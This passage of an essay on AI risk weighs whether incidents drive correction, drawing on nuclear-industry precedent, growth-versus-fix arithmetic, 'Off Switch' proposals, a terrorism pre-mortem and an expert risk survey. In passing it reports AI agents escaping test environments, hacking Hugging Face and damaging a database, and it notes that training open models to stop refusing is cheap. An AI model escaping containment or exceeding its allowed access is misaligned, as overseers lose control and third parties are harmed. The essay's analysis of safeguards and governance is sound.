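Optimists reasonably argue that incidents like these make a catastrophe less likely. A visible failure gives investigators something to study, safety staff evidence to use against impatient managers, and politicians a reason to act. If the failure shares a cause with a possible catastrophe, fixing that cause prevents both. On this view, an industry with no small accidents would be the most dangerous kind, because nobody in it would learn anything.

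People sometimes respond before an accident happens. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes the response after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. In April, Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in leading banks to discuss the danger. Other AI companies tightened restrictions on their own models, and even some opponents of heavy regulation began to consider requiring government approval before release. By early December, the main federal response was the voluntary accord.

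Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of the optimistic case in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish inventing a capability from adopting it in important work, and argue that adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they operate and because regulators and customers demand more evidence of safety where mistakes would do serious harm. Errors should therefore appear first in uses where they do less damage. A hospital can learn from what coding agents did to a start-up's database before it gives an agent access to patient records.

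Narayanan and Kapoor also argue for resilience over what they call nonproliferation, or trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. They prefer policies that help under almost any assumption, such as stronger defences for likely targets, because experts disagree so much about the probability of catastrophe. They think nonproliferation is brittle because it fails once a capable model leaks. They also argue that it leaves society dependent on a few suppliers, which creates the single points of failure that make correlated failures so damaging.

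The July attack counts against the part of this argument that relies on slow adoption. The agents broke into Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's tests, so the attack did not depend on customers adopting them. But Hugging Face's defences support the case for resilience, since they stopped an intrusion that OpenAI had not noticed.

The American nuclear industry is the best precedent for learning from an accident. In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends experienced staff, some from rival plants, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shares lessons from events at any of them, so an engineer's warning about stuck valves should no longer stay inside one company. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other" because another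 meltdown anywhere could have closed them all.

INPO's influence grew when a regulator was willing to act. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's leaders a damning assessment, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Over the 1980s, unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year to fewer than two, though INPO can't take all the credit because the NRC had also tightened its rules.

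Even this system missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, the plant whose 1977 event had foreshadowed Three Mile Island. Staff had seen signs of a leak for years before workers found, in 2002, that the leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel down to a thin inner lining.

AI developers have some stake in each other's safety, since a disaster at one company could bring strict regulation for all. But most nuclear companies in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost nothing by helping a plant in another state. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and details of how an agent escaped may reveal how its developer trained it. An AI version of INPO would probably need backing from a regulator, as INPO had, and perhaps from insurers too. The insurer that American nuclear companies jointly own considers INPO's grades when setting premiums.

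### Why correction may fall behind

The optimistic argument requires people to correct failures faster than they create opportunities for new ones. Suppose the use of AI grows by a factor g each year, and corrections remove a fraction s of the failures per use. The number of failures then changes by:

g × (1 − s)

If use grows by a factor of g each year and corrections remove a share s of the failures per use, the yearly number of failures changes by a factor of g(1 − s). The number falls only if s exceeds 1 − 1/g. If use doubles every year, for example, corrections must remove more than half of the failures per use each year.

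Trout and colleagues estimate that frontier AI use grew by a factor of 4.5 each year from 2023 to 2025 (g = 4.5), so corrections had to cut failures per use by 78% a year to keep the total constant. Incidents doubled each year, so the actual reduction was about 56%. That is rapid by the standards of most industries, but too slow to stop incidents from rising. The figures are noisy and count incidents of every kind. Developers might be correcting dangerous failures much faster or much more slowly than embarrassing ones.

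A warning also has to lead to the right correction, and earlier cases show three ways this can fail. People can dispute what the warning means, as they still do with the Hugging Face attack. They can get used to it, as NASA's managers did with foam strikes. Or they can repair the part that broke and leave the cause alone, as the owner of Davis-Besse did after 1977. OpenAI's September escape may be another example of the third, because blocking each route to the internet is necessary but does not explain why the agents keep looking for one.

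The FAA's 2018 decision is harder for optimists to explain, because its analysts recognized the danger and estimated its size, yet the agency still chose a slow repair over an immediate halt. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects a similar pattern with military AI. He told VOA that deadly mistakes will happen repeatedly until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider.

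Some changes could make a later correction impossible, however alarmed people became. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what would stop governments from restraining AI if they decided that they had to. He identifies three likely developments:

- AI hardware spreads so widely that governments can't monitor it.
- Better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with less computing power.
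- Somebody releases a catastrophically dangerous model, which others can then copy.

None of these needs to cause an incident when it happens. Barnett thinks it may be difficult or impossible to recognise the point of no return, so he recommends preserving the ability to intervene while doing so is cheap. Someone could make the same argument every year whether or not the danger was real, so the case depends heavily on the cost, which he describes as relatively small. Companies might agree if they had to report where they kept their chips, but probably not if they had to wait for permission to train a model.

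Barnett had made a related proposal a year earlier. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) urge governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards human extinction as the likely result of the present course, and they favour using the switch. But a government that considers catastrophe unlikely might still want to be able to stop a dangerous project. Their list of about 400 unanswered research questions includes what emergency plan would suit companies and governments.

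Stix and colleagues also argue for preparing early. If a society is already in what they call a state of vulnerability, the next malfunction could cause a loss of control, leaving no time to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that society can avoid that state by limiting what each AI system can reach. Both sides therefore have reason to support strict limits on access, though they disagree about whether such limits would be enough.

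### What experts expect

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of a large terrorist attack carried out with AI. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out how it came about. The researchers took their threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from recent AI laws. The Harvard Gazette interviewed one of them, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

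Casper expects such an attack to involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Training an open model to stop refusing requests costs at most a few thousand dollars, and he counts about 15,000 such "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. Open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, so he thinks an open model could match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas.

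For closed models, Casper recommends several layers of protection:

- removing dangerous research, such as work on pathogens, from the training data
- training the model extensively to refuse disguised requests
- monitoring what users ask, what the model answers and what actions it takes
- watching for users who ask repeatedly about dangerous subjects

He considers these strong in combination but concedes that the first also makes the model less useful to legitimate scientists. Open models have far fewer reliable safeguards, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Stopping such an attack would therefore depend heavily on defences outside the model, and limiting its damage would depend heavily on recovery.

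In Casper's judgement, "something's eventually going to happen", and the risk is credible within months or a year or two. A pre-mortem assumes the disaster happens, so it can help people find weaknesses but is poor evidence of how likely the disaster is. Other specialists are less alarmed. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds limited evidence that the technology significantly improves terrorists' operational capability, and CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects its effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

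Newer evidence weakens the strongest form of the sceptical view. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, describes its writer's interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said they had used leading AI systems to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. The article also reports that US government investigators obtained viable plans for mass-casualty attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four companies can monitor their users, so either they don't apply Casper's layers fully or the layers don't cover conventional attacks well. Carrying out an attack still takes much more than a plan, and the article acknowledges that no known case has reached the catastrophic threshold.

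*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger exercise, which covered AI risks of every kind. In late 2025, 272 experts used the Delphi method to rate 24 risks for the next five years. Participants in a Delphi survey answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can change their answers. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far higher threshold than the one in the American state laws.

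The experts estimated that if governments and companies added no new protections, 18 of the 24 risks would have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical protections, only five would still have more than a 10% chance, including dangerous capabilities and the combined category of weapons and cyberattacks. By these estimates, institutions could lower the chance to 10% or less for roughly 13 of the risks by acting.

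Governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that do not keep pace with AI, was one of the 24 risks. It was not among the five most severe, and the panel's average estimate with practical protections was between 5% and 10%. The related risk of competition between developers or countries ranked among the top five, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe if nobody added protections. These experts apparently worried more about what pushes institutions to neglect safety than about weak rules themselves. The categories overlap, though, so an expert who blamed a future cyberattack on poor regulation could have counted it under either heading.

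The probabilities are difficult to take literally. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be closer to the 21.5% that the panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Experts may also have had different disasters in mind, because the threshold covers both deaths and financial losses, and a financial crash could cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

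The panel's answers about responsibility don't depend on those probabilities. The panel judged AI users and the public most vulnerable, but gave developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most of the responsibility for reducing the risks. Those with the most power to prevent a disaster would therefore suffer only part of the harm, which weakens their reason to act on a warning. The experts gave their answers before the 2026 incidents, the pauses and the accord. Asking the same people again would show whether a year of warnings had made them more or less confident in institutions.
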